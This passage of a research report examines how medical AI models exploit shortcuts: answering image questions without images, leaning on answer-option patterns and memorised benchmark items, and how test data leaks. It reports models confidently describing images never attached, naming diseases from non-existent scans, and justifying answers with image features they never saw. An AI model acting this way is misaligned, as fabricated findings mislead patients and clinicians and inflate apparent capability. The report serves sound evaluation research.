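| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 66.3 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 | 67.4 | 37.1 |
| o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 61.7 | 37.7 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 | 58.9 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 | 46.3 | 3.4 |

DeepSeek-VL2 did badly even with images, scoring 38% on JAMA.

To interpret these figures, a reader also needs to know what random guessing would score. With five options per NEJM question, that is 20%. The share of its above-chance score that GPT-5 kept without images is

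(67.6 − 20) / (80.9 − 20) = 47.6 / 60.9 = 0.78

The same calculation gives 0.94 on JAMA, where guessing scores about 25%, and 0.38 on the 175 questions. These shares don't show how often GPT-5 ignored a picture it was given, because it may have used the picture even when the text would have been enough.

GPT-5 answered 66 of the 175 questions correctly without the images, compared with the 35 expected from guessing. Luck is very unlikely to explain that gap. Gu and colleagues suggest that the models used patterns in the dataset or had memorised questions, many of which are public online.

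Without images, GPT-4o scored far below chance because it often refused to answer. A low score without images can therefore reflect caution, and it doesn't mean a model reads images well. With images, GPT-4o had the lowest score of the five models in the table.

### Changing the options and swapping the picture

Gu and colleagues next shuffled the options of the 175 questions. Without images, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 each lost 7 to 11 correct answers, while o4-mini lost none. With images, the change ranged from 6 fewer correct answers to 8 more. Some of the losses may therefore be random variation, and the order of the options explains at most part of the models' success.

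Replacing one to four of the wrong options with unrelated options from other questions, while keeping the right answer, had a clearer effect. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy.

| Wrong options replaced | Without image | With image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| One | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| Two | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| Three | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| Four | 20.0% | 90.9% |

The questions became easier with the image, because unrelated options are easy to rule out, but without it GPT-5's accuracy fell to exactly the level of guessing. This suggests that GPT-5 had been relying on a clue in the original set of options. Question writers choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, so the right answer may be the one that has most in common with the rest. GPT-5 may also have recognised the set of options from its training data, and the result is consistent with either explanation.

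In another version, the researchers replaced one wrong option with "Unknown". A model that chose "Unknown" because the image was missing would have scored lower, but GPT-5's accuracy rose to 42.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini also improved, while o3 got slightly worse.

For 40 other NEJM questions, the researchers replaced the picture with one that matched a wrong option, making that option the right answer. Accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% for GPT-5, from 80.8% to 47.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 76.7% to 52.5% for o3 and from 71.7% to 37.5% for o4-mini. It rose slightly for GPT-4o, from 36.7% to 41.7%.

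Gu and colleagues read these drops as a sign that models rely on learned links between pictures and answers. But the scores also show that the models used the new pictures. If GPT-5 had kept all its old answers, it could have scored at most 16.7%, because 83.3% of those answers were now wrong. It scored 35 points higher. The researchers acknowledge that the new pictures may have been harder to interpret. Any text written for the original patient may also have still pointed to the old diagnosis.

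### What the models wrote about their answers

Asking a model to explain its reasoning did not reliably expose or correct these problems. When Gu and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning on about 100 questions from NEJM and VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, accuracy fell for every model except o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points.

The researchers also read the explanations by hand. In some, the model gave the right answer but supported it with features of an image it had never received. In others, it misread the image and then reasoned carefully from that mistake. The audit gives examples of these faults but doesn't report how often they occurred.

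### Medical knowledge or a shortcut?

A good score without images isn't necessarily a fault. If a question describes a lifelong smoker who is losing weight and coughing up blood, a doctor would suspect lung cancer before seeing the scan. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks for Gu and colleagues judged that most JAMA questions could be solved from the text. GPT-5's score of 82.9% on the JAMA benchmark without images may therefore largely reflect real medical knowledge, but it is poor evidence that GPT-5 can read images.

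One way to separate knowledge from quirks of the test is to train a model on some of a benchmark's questions, without the images, and test it on the rest. If its score rises sharply, the questions share patterns that a model can learn. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports gains of 17.9 and 13.1 points on two non-medical benchmarks built from templates. The training helped little on MMMU, a collection of university-level questions, although GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. GPT-4o probably relied more on general knowledge or memorised questions than on patterns shared across the test.

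In a more extreme example from *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading image model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its lead must have come from the text, since it had no access to the X-rays.

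Neither test shows whether a model uses an image when it has one. To find out, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, kept the question fixed and swapped in another patient's X-ray. For example, if the question is about fluid around the lungs, the answer should stay the same when the new patient also has fluid and change when the new patient has none. A model that answers only from the wording of the question will give the same answer both times.

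The researchers tested eight openly available systems on 2,548 yes/no questions. For questions about whether a finding was present, the last two columns of the table show how many of a system's correct answers changed after each swap.

| System | Accuracy | Changed, same finding | Changed, opposite finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
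| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

An ideal system would have 0% in the third column and 100% in the fourth. The top three clearly used the X-ray, but after the swap they repeated about half of their correct answers, even though those answers were now wrong. LLaVA-Med received the X-rays but answered "yes" to every question. On the 452 questions where the finding was present, the text-only system scored 91.8%, but answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

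Researchers who swap images to test whether a model uses them should count how many answers change as well as how many are correct. *ModaLens* (2026) describes a test of 427 swaps, each of which changed the correct answer. Accuracy fell only from 57.9% to 45.7%, but just 6.8% of the answers changed, so most of the correct answers after the swap must have been old answers that happened to fit the new image.

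### Examination questions without images

When a question has no image to remove, researchers can change the answer options instead. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using MedQA, a benchmark of questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination. They sampled 100 questions and replaced the right answer to each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this new option was correct for 68 of them.

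All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points, although the paper's text and table differ on which model lost how much.

Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on familiar answer patterns. But the altered questions are also legitimately harder, because a model must be confident enough to reject every specific treatment or diagnosis listed rather than just pick the best option. The study did not test doctors on the same questions, so it doesn't show how much of the drop is specific to AI. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models designed to reason at length before answering, had the smallest drops.

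### Newer models

Asadi and colleagues repeated the missing-image test on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. They report that the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average across six benchmarks, three of them medical. That figure includes answers that would be right by chance, so it overstates the problem. The table applies the earlier calculation to their counts for 2,000 five-option specialist medical questions from the MedXpertQA-MM benchmark.

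| Model | With image | Without image | Above-chance score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 31% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than its predecessor with images and lower without them. The higher score is a real improvement, but the lower one could partly reflect refusals, as with GPT-4o.

The researchers then removed every question that any of these three models had answered correctly without the image. Only 514 of the 2,000 remained, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on them, with images, was 52.3%. Three models guessing independently among five options would remove 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions by luck alone, so the removals don't show that three quarters of the questions were faulty. The remaining questions are also likely to be harder than average.

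Newer models still often respond as if a missing image were present. When Asadi and colleagues asked about pictures they had never attached, the leading models described them confidently more than 60% of the time on average. When asked for a diagnosis from a non-existent scan or photograph, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than it reported a normal result. A patient whose upload failed could receive such a diagnosis without any warning. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026) found that vision-language models still gave confident yes/no answers when the image was black or belonged to another case.

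GPT-5.1 scored lower when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a guess than when the prompt did not mention the missing image. Benchmark designers could therefore miss some questions that are answerable without the image if they look for them by asking a model to guess. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that the model had learned something about the benchmark datasets in training.

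Memorised questions remain a problem for benchmarks generally. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reviewed 56 medical benchmarks for language models and found widespread failure to guard against test questions leaking into training data. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) offers a benchmark whose questions researchers can regenerate. A model can't answer the new questions by recalling old answers, but the answer options can still contain clues.

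Openly available models show much the same pattern as the older commercial ones. Wang and colleagues tested 13 configurations on six benchmarks, including NEJM and JAMA, and measured an average accuracy of 62.6% with the full question and 54.0% without the image. On a set of 1,000 questions they built to have fewer shortcuts, the average fell to 26.6% with the image and 5.2% without it. They selected these questions partly for their dependence on the image, so the low scores do not measure how the models would do on ordinary cases.

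Some of the newest models have been tested only on unaltered benchmarks. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Fable 5 on eight benchmarks, four of them with images. It refused 17.4% of the MedQA questions and answered 96.6% of the rest correctly. The study's methods include no run with images removed or options altered, so the score does not measure whether Fable 5 would also do well on the questions that Bedi and colleagues changed. None of these studies ran Gu and colleagues' full series of tests on a model released in 2026.

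## Tests of the data and of the model's behaviour

Many tests for shortcut cues take little effort and don't require looking inside the model, but most of the imaging research that Vásquez-Venegas and colleagues surveyed does not use them. An evaluator can test the data before anyone trains a model, and later alter the inputs to see how the model's score changes.

### Dating every input

The easiest test is to compare the date of each input with the moment of prediction. *EHR2Trace* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that stores both the time of an event and the time its record became available, and admits an item only if neither falls after the prediction. In a public sample of hospital records, the records of 71% of timed events became available later than the events happened.

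Yang and colleagues also trained models to predict a stand-in for death, with and without diagnoses that carried too early a date.

| Training records | Test records | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Backdated diagnoses | Backdated diagnoses | 0.965 |
| Backdated diagnoses | Only what was available | 0.642 |
| Only what was available | Only what was available | 0.829 |

The backdated diagnoses inflated the score by 0.136. They also made the model perform far worse on records without late information than a model that had never relied on such information. A developer who finds this kind of leak therefore has to retrain the model.

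Joining tables or calculating averages can also bring in information from after the prediction date. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026) describes a safeguard for models that predict students' results from course-platform logs. The safeguard cuts off every source table at the prediction date before joining them, records the latest date in the data used for each group of inputs, and stops the run if any of these dates is too late.

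Some inputs have no date. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports an audit of an earlier version of its model, which predicts deaths in intensive care. The inputs had included total length of stay, which was linked to death but which nobody knows until discharge. The researchers removed length of stay, left out undated diagnosis codes and replaced all their earlier results.

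A date check misses information that was available in time but reflects what staff already suspected. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) notes that clinical notes may mention a planned action before anyone formally carries it out. The check also depends on the quality of the dates. When a record doesn't show when a result became available, Yang and colleagues' software assumes it was available at once and flags the assumption.

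### Checking how the data were split and prepared

Even when the inputs are correctly dated, the score can be inflated if the test cases influence the model. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured the effect of five common mistakes of this kind. The benchmark compares a correct and a faulty version of each model on the same data split, in 600 pairs covering eight datasets and three types of model.

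| Mistake | Average change in AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing categories with their average outcome, calculated from all cases | +0.024 | 0.006 to 0.049 |
| Choosing inputs by using the labels of all cases | +0.019 | 0.006 to 0.034 |
| Copying a fifth of the test cases into the training data | +0.015 | 0.004 to 0.028 |
| Rescaling inputs by using all cases | 0.000 | −0.001 to 0.000 |
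| Filling gaps with medians from all cases | −0.001 | −0.003 to 0.000 |

The three mistakes that raised the score all gave the model access to test labels. In the first, each category was replaced by the average outcome of its cases. The categories were random, so they could not have helped a model without that access. But each had only about five cases, so a test case's own outcome made up much of the average. The gain rose to 0.059 with two cases per category and fell to 0.006 with 50.

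These gains are small compared with many earlier in this report, partly because correct models already scored above 0.98 on half of the datasets. The benchmark also leaves out the faults that matter most in institutional records: information from after the outcome, inputs that stand in for the label, and records of the same patient in both the training and test data.

Hendel (2026), in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, measured the last of these in intensive care records. The models classified records by whether the patient developed sepsis. Replacing some of the training records with records from other hours for the test patients raised the AUROC by 0.017. The increase was 0.120 when the developer filled gaps by repeating each patient's last measurement, a common practice that makes a patient's records easier to recognise.

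Putting the same patient's data in both the training and test sets can lead a developer to choose the wrong method. When Hendel split each patient's hours between the two sets, repeating old values appeared to improve forecasts of sepsis by 0.163. When each patient's data was in only one set, the improvement was 0.046.

Software can catch some of these faults. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) describes a package that keeps all records from one patient, laboratory or study on the same side of a split. The package also looks for near-duplicates and for single inputs that nearly reveal the label. In a case study with gene-activity data from several studies, the AUROC was 0.791 without safeguards and 0.611 with them.

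Splitting the data correctly does not prevent an input from leaking the labels. In a demonstration with artificial data, Korkmaz added one variable calculated from the labels, and the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.92 although the split was unchanged. The package scans for such inputs with a threshold of 0.90, so it can miss weaker cues. It also shuffles the labels to check whether a model's score could be due to chance, but a score that passes may come from either a cue or genuine evidence.

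### Training a model on the cue alone

Next, the evaluator trains a simple model only on the suspected cue, such as the hospital, the device or the length of the text. If this simple model scores nearly as well as the full model, the full model's score is no evidence that it uses anything other than the cue.

A model given only the shortcut cues sometimes outperforms one given the medical data. In the hip fracture study, Badgeley and colleagues gave one model only facts about the hospital's process, such as the scanner and the priority of the order. Its AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the model that used the X-rays. Adding the X-rays to the process facts did not improve performance.

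Hendel ran a similar comparison for forecasts of sepsis over the next 12 hours. A model given only how long patients had been in intensive care and how often staff had taken each measurement scored 0.761 on new patients. Adding the measured values raised the score to only 0.779.

In studies that follow people for years, the date on which a person's record starts can be a cue. Suppose a database ends in December 2025 and a model predicts who will fall ill within five years. People who joined in 2024 have had little time to fall ill, so if researchers count them as healthy, a recent date predicts good health. *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (2026) recommends counting the records that start too close to the end of the data and testing whether a model can work out the date from the other inputs. It also recommends measuring how well the date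 alone predicts the outcome, where any result above chance is a warning.

Even if a model given only the cue scores well, the full model may not use that cue. A low score rules out only the cue tested, and researchers can test only the cues they already suspect.

### Auditing every recorded attribute

Dataset audits reduce the guesswork by checking every attribute that the dataset's creators recorded. One audit tool is G-AUDIT, from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, which The Jerusalem Post covered in August 2026 in *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which gives each attribute two scores.

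Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label:

utility = H(label) − H(label | attribute)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the label before the attribute is known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. The tool also adjusts the result for chance.

Detectability measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the input. A network might do this indirectly, by recognising the disease and predicting the attribute that usually goes with it. Where the disease affects the image, the researchers therefore train separate networks on the sick and the healthy cases.

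An attribute is a likely shortcut cue if it scores high on both. The table shows the results for a public collection of 25,331 skin lesion images, where the task was to tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
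| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The networks could detect each image's original height and width even though the researchers had first resized all the images to the same dimensions. These attributes probably indicate the camera or the clinic. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but was almost unrelated to malignancy in this dataset, so it was an unlikely shortcut, though a model could still work less well for some skin colours.

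Even a utility as small as 0.05 can matter. If half of the lesions were malignant, a yes/no attribute that matched the label 63% of the time would have a utility of about 0.05 and an AUROC of 0.63. To estimate the possible harm to performance, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images and varied its utility. They tested the trained models on images where the mark always indicated the wrong label. When the mark's utility was similar to that of the real attributes, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because the mark was perfectly detectable and its link to the label was completely reversed.

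The tool also works on text and tables. In medical notes, the clinical specialty was more informative than the patient's race or sex about two of three kinds of stigmatising language. In intensive care data, many of the most detectable attributes were markers for missing values, which again reflect what staff chose to measure. *Data AUDIT* (2023) reports that an earlier version of the method reliably found nearly invisible marks in tests with hundreds of trained models.

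An audit like this misses any attribute nobody recorded. It also can't separate shortcut cues from real evidence, because a real sign of disease would score high on both measures. An expert therefore has to judge the results.

Hendel's audit instead tests whether records can be recognised as belonging to the same patient. A classifier predicts whether two records come from one patient, and its AUROC should be about 0.5 if nothing in them is distinctive. The AUROC was 0.916 for the intensive care records and 0.993 when old values were repeated. A high AUROC is a reason to check the split between training and test data, but it doesn't measure how much a model's score is inflated. For example, tracks of individual ships were about as recognisable (0.955) as patients whose values the developer had repeated for up to six hours (0.946), but overlap between training and test data raised the score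 by 0.019 for the ships and 0.057 for the patients.

### Changing or covering part of the input

Training a model on the cue alone shows whether the cue is enough for a good score. To find out whether a trained model uses the cue, the evaluator changes or removes it in the test cases without retraining the model. Training a new model without the cue shows whether a model needs the cue to score well.

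These tests can give different results. The Strasbourg network relied on paragraph numbers, but a retrained network performed adequately without them. In the Employment Tribunal data, the revealing phrases alone were enough for a fairly good score, but the full model scored almost as well without them.

Masking can test for cues that nobody has named, as long as experts agree where the medical evidence is. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, used 93,203 chest X-rays from a Spanish collection and made five versions of each:

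- the full image
- the image with the lungs removed along their outline
- the image with a rectangle around the lungs removed
- the lungs alone
- the rectangle alone

The researchers trained a separate model on each version. For pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, every model had an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.93 on images masked like those it was trained on. When the whole rectangle was missing, the lowest AUROC for any of five conditions was 0.74, for pneumonia. The researchers also showed 75 images to a radiology resident, who found only two of the 35 cases of disease in images without the lungs or the rectangle. One of the two cases was an enlarged heart, which was still visible.

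The model trained on full images scored 0.86 for effusion when the lungs were missing and 0.47 when it had only the lungs. The fluid collects around the lungs, so some of the real evidence may lie outside their outline, and these scores are weaker evidence than they seem that the model ignored the lungs. The same model scored 0.91 when it had only a larger rectangle around the lungs. The high scores of models trained without the rectangle are better evidence of a shortcut, because removing it takes away more of the surrounding area and hides the shape of the lungs.

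The team repeated the experiment with 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors diagnose glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, by examining the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The model trained on full images scored 0.68. Models trained and tested on images without the disc scored 0.58, and those trained and tested without a rectangle around the disc scored 0.44. These lower scores would be expected if models use the disc.

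A cue can also be inside the medically relevant region. The size of the optic disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma, but changing the size of the visible area in only the sick or only the healthy eyes strongly affected the scores. Covering everything except the disc would not expose a model that relied on the disc's size.

The mask can also introduce a cue. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification* reports that digitally removing the skull from brain scans led networks to use artificially introduced features related to brain volume. A model that was not trained on masked images may also score lower on them simply because they look unfamiliar. Covering an unimportant area of the same size helps to check for this.

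### Stratified and matched test sets

An evaluator can also change which cases are in the test without altering the inputs. A stratified test scores the model separately on cases with and without the cue, as in the chest drain studies. A large gap between the scores is a warning that the model may be relying on the cue, although the two groups may also differ in how ill the patients are.

A matched test set makes the sick and healthy groups alike in the suspected cues. Badgeley and colleagues took each of the 207 hip X-rays with a fracture in their test set and looked for the most similar X-ray without a fracture. They repeated the matching with increasingly long lists of variables.

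| Matched on | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient traits, including pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Patient traits and hospital process | 0.52 |

The first row shows that the smaller test set did not cause the fall. Many researchers would have matched only on age and sex and missed the problem.

Badgeley and colleagues then applied the method to the other hip fracture model, from Adelaide, and its AUROC stayed at 0.99. This is a weaker test because fewer variables were available for matching, but it is good evidence that the model did not depend on the available ones. Its developers had about twice as many training images, with a higher share of fractures, and had cropped them to a detailed view of the hip.

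Matching cannot balance a variable that nobody recorded. It can also remove real evidence, as matching on symptoms did in the COVID-19 audio study.

### Held-out hospitals

To test for site signatures, an evaluator can train a model on all hospitals but one, test it on the remaining one, and repeat this for each hospital. If the model scores lower on the excluded hospital than on the training hospitals, it may be relying on site signatures. As with the COVID-19 X-rays, though, the drop can have other causes. The score can also stay stable when the model relies on a cue that the hospitals share.

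Sourget and colleagues' external test shows that a drop in performance on new data can be hard to interpret. On X-rays from the American NIH collection, models trained without the rectangle around the lungs scored only 0.52 to 0.58, as expected if they had learned cues specific to the Spanish images. But models trained on the lungs alone did little better, at 0.53 to 0.60. The researchers tested all the models on full images. Those trained on masked images had never seen full ones, so their low scores may partly reflect that change.

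Splitting the data by date does not remove the need to separate patients or hospitals. In Hendel's mortgage data, 75% of the loans had records both before and after the cut-off date, and this overlap raised the score.

### Searching for groups with many errors

An evaluator who has no particular cue in mind can look for groups of cases in which the model makes unusually many mistakes. The simplest way is to read through the errors, which is how a radiologist noticed that a model was missing pneumothoraces in patients without chest drains. Software can also group similar cases and rank the groups by error rate. An expert then examines the worst groups to find out what their cases have in common.

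This search works only if the test set includes enough cases where the cue fails. If every sick patient in the test set had a chest drain and no healthy one did, a model that relied only on drains would make no mistakes, so no group would have a higher error rate than another.

Searching many groups also produces false alarms. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of all cases and the software forms 100 groups of 30 cases each. Even if the errors are spread at random, two or three groups can be expected to have an error rate of 23% or more. A group with a high error rate therefore needs a second test on new cases.

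### How many cases a test needs

Matching and stratifying both shrink the test set. Badgeley and colleagues began with 5,970 test images and had 411 left after matching. For a model that is only guessing, the standard error of the AUROC with *n* sick and *n* healthy cases is roughly

1 / √(6n)

About 95% of results fall within two standard errors of 0.50, which gives the following ranges.

| Cases in each group | Likely AUROC of a model that is guessing |
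|---|---|
| 20 | 0.32 to 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| 207 | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| 1,600 | 0.48 to 0.52 |

With 20 cases in each group, a score of 0.65 could come from guessing. The fully matched hip fracture test is large enough to rule out a score near the original 0.78, but not to rule out a slight ability to recognise fractures. Its uncertainty is probably greater than the formula gives, because the 411 images came from only 186 patients.

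The number of separate patients, machines or hospitals can matter more than the number of records. Hendel could not run the patient-recognition type of audit on data from 20 wind turbines, regardless of how many readings each supplied. Asia Research News' *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* describes a 2026 review of commercial radiology AI products, which found that reported datasets might be too small to compare performance between the sexes. Splitting such a dataset by both sex and scanner would leave even fewer cases in each group.

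## Finding and removing cues inside the model

Researchers can also look for cues by examining how a model reaches its answers, and some try to train the model not to use the cues.

### Heat maps

A heat map colours each part of an image by how much it influenced the model's answer. Some methods cover the image one patch at a time and record how much the output changes. Many others use the gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change if a pixel, or a number inside the network, changed slightly.

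The horse classifier's heat map was easy to interpret because anyone could see that the tag in the corner wasn't part of a horse. Many medical cues are harder to spot. Achara and colleagues point out that researchers usually inspect heat maps one image at a time and assume that people can see the cue. Networks can recognise a patient's sex or race from a brain scan, for example, but clinicians generally can't find features that reliably reveal either.

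If a model recognises a hospital by the sharpness of its X-rays, the heat map may highlight the lungs along with everything else, because sharpness is a property of the whole image. A radiologist who expects to see the lungs highlighted will then find nothing wrong. The map shows which regions mattered but not which property of those regions. Julius Adebayo and colleagues warned in 2022 that explanations of this kind can miss a cue nobody suspects. The maps can also differ between two models trained on the same data from different random starting points.

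### Comparing the heat maps of three models

OSCAR, the method that Achara and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces inspection by eye with a statistical comparison. It uses three models. One is the model under test. Another predicts the same disease but comes from training data in which the suspected attribute, such as sex, is balanced between sick and healthy patients. The last predicts the attribute itself. The comparison has four steps:

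1. Make a heat map of every test image for each model.
2. Divide the images into regions and rank the regions of each map by their average importance.
3. Take the median rank of each region across all images, which gives one ranking per model.
4. Measure how far the tested model's ranking agrees with the attribute model's ranking, beyond what the balanced model's ranking explains.

The result is a partial correlation, which is near 0 if the two rankings have nothing more in common and near 1 if they agree almost completely.

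Achara and colleagues tried this on 10,000 CheXpert X-rays, with the task of detecting fluid around the lungs. They chose the training images so that all but 25 of the patients with fluid were women and all but 25 of the others were men. The partial correlation with the sex model was at least 0.90 for one type of network and between 0.76 and 0.80 for another. It fell towards zero as they raised the share of exceptions to 40%.

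The regions behind this agreement were scattered across the chest, and the researchers suggest that the shadow of breast tissue may be one reason. In photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was gender, the regions clustered around the lower face. Reducing the influence of the suspect regions raised accuracy in the worst-performing group of faces from 21% to 75% with one type of network. On chest X-rays, the same correction raised worst-group accuracy only from 26% to 30% with that network, and slightly lowered it with the other. Suppressing particular regions evidently does little against a cue spread over the whole image.

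OSCAR can detect a cue that people can't see, but somebody still has to suspect the cue and record it for the training images. The method also needs images that line up with one another, and it inherits any faults in the heat maps.

### Probes in MedCLIP

A neural network processes an image in a series of layers, each turning the previous layer's output into new numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers attach to one of these layers. It multiplies each of the layer's numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Training the probe doesn't change the network. If the probe predicts something well, the layer contains that information in an easily readable form.

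Boland and colleagues used probes to find out where in a network artificial cues take effect. They added either faint noise or a small square to chest X-rays so that the cue matched the diagnosis. They measured each probe's confidence as the distance of its output, a number between 0 and 1, from 0.5. Compared with a model trained on unaltered X-rays, the noise made probes overconfident in the earliest layers, while the square made them overconfident only in later layers. The researchers attribute this difference to a network needing little processing to pick up a simple texture but more to pick up a local object.

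Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same pattern with real cues. They attached 17 probes to MedCLIP's image network, one after each of its 16 building blocks and one at the end. The probes predicted disease rather than the presence of a drain or the type of scanner, so only differences in confidence between groups of patients could be evidence of these cues.

On the NIH X-rays, confidence stayed low through the first 13 blocks, whether or not patients had a pneumothorax or a drain. It then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with a pneumothorax and stayed below 0.25 for patients without one. Among patients without one, it was higher for those labelled as having a drain. Pedersen and colleagues consider this consistent with a localised cue.

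This is weak evidence that the model used drains. Confidence also rose late for sick patients without a drain, and the edge of a collapsed lung is a local detail, so a model relying on that edge could produce the same curve. The measure treats outputs of 0.1 and 0.9 as equally confident because they are equally far from 0.5, so higher confidence in a healthy patient may mean that the probe was surer of disease or surer of health.

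For pneumothorax in the Spanish data, confidence jumped at the third block. That resembles the effect of noise and might reflect differences between the two manufacturers' machines. But the group whose images carry the "R", a localised cue, had too few sick patients for a reliable curve. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that they can't tell from the curves which cue was involved. They also caution that they studied only one model and that the datasets contained errors, including a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases.

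### Information that a model contains but does not use

A probe that predicts the cue does not show that the model uses it, because a layer can contain information that has no effect on the final answer.

Achara and colleagues found that a probe could predict a patient's sex almost as well from a model trained on balanced data (AUROC 0.909) as from one trained on heavily skewed data (0.924). Yet the balanced model was much more accurate in its worst-performing group. With the other type of network, balancing reduced the probe's AUROC more, from 0.877 to 0.758, but the probe could still predict sex fairly well.

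In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023), Alexander Brown and colleagues proposed a test of whether a model uses such information. The test varies how strongly the model encodes an attribute and checks whether the fairness of its predictions changes. Suppose a developer trains five versions of a model, with age ranging from almost unreadable in the first to very easy to read in the last. If the gap in accuracy between young and old patients widens steadily as age becomes easier to read, the model is probably using age as a shortcut. If the gap stays the same, it probably has another cause.

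Achara and colleagues report that the test showed clinical models often encode age or sex, but that this does not always lead to unfair predictions. The test requires several trained models and can examine only recorded attributes.

### Adding one disease to an X-ray

Researchers can test more directly whether a model uses a feature by editing the image. They add or remove that feature, keep everything else the same and measure how the prediction changes. DeGrave and colleagues did this by swapping the side markers on two COVID-19 X-rays. Image generators now let researchers do the same with signs of disease.

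In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) describe a free tool that adds a finding to a real chest X-ray in response to a short written prompt. They took X-rays that showed no disease and made six new versions of each, adding an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs, fluid around the lungs, pneumonia, a hernia or a lung mass. They then ran four published models on the original and edited images.

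When the tool added any one finding, all four models changed their predictions for all the others. A model that judged each disease on its own evidence would raise its hernia prediction when the tool added a hernia, and change little else. In ElixrB, a foundation model, predictions of pneumonia and of fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 percentile points when the tool added a different finding. Ark+, another foundation model, was affected least, but adding a lung mass still raised its other predictions by 20 to 58 points. The models seem to have learned that patients with one disease often have others, so that a sign of any illness became a cue for all of them.

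The size of the effect is uncertain because the tool also changes other things in the image. An enlarged heart also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other findings, and in 92% of those with added fluid in the lungs, where it makes medical sense. A model that predicts an enlarged heart in these images may be right. The two doctors who reviewed 800 edited images judged 93% of them realistic, but they saw no real X-rays for comparison. Cooke and colleagues add that the edited images may contain changes that people can't see.

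The researchers also trained a model on real and edited NIH images together. Its AUROC was 3% to 19% higher in internal tests than that of an existing model trained only on real NIH images, and 1% to 11% higher for five of six findings in external tests. Because the comparison model already existed, other differences in training may explain part of the gain. Each edited image contained only one added finding, and the new model had the opposite fault of tending to underestimate the chance of one disease when another was present.

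### Sparse autoencoders and chest drains

The methods described so far work best when somebody already has a cue in mind. A sparse autoencoder might help find new ones. It is a second network that rebuilds the numbers in one layer of a model from a large set of features, only a few of which can be active at once. Each feature tends to respond to something people can recognise, such as a tube or a line of text.

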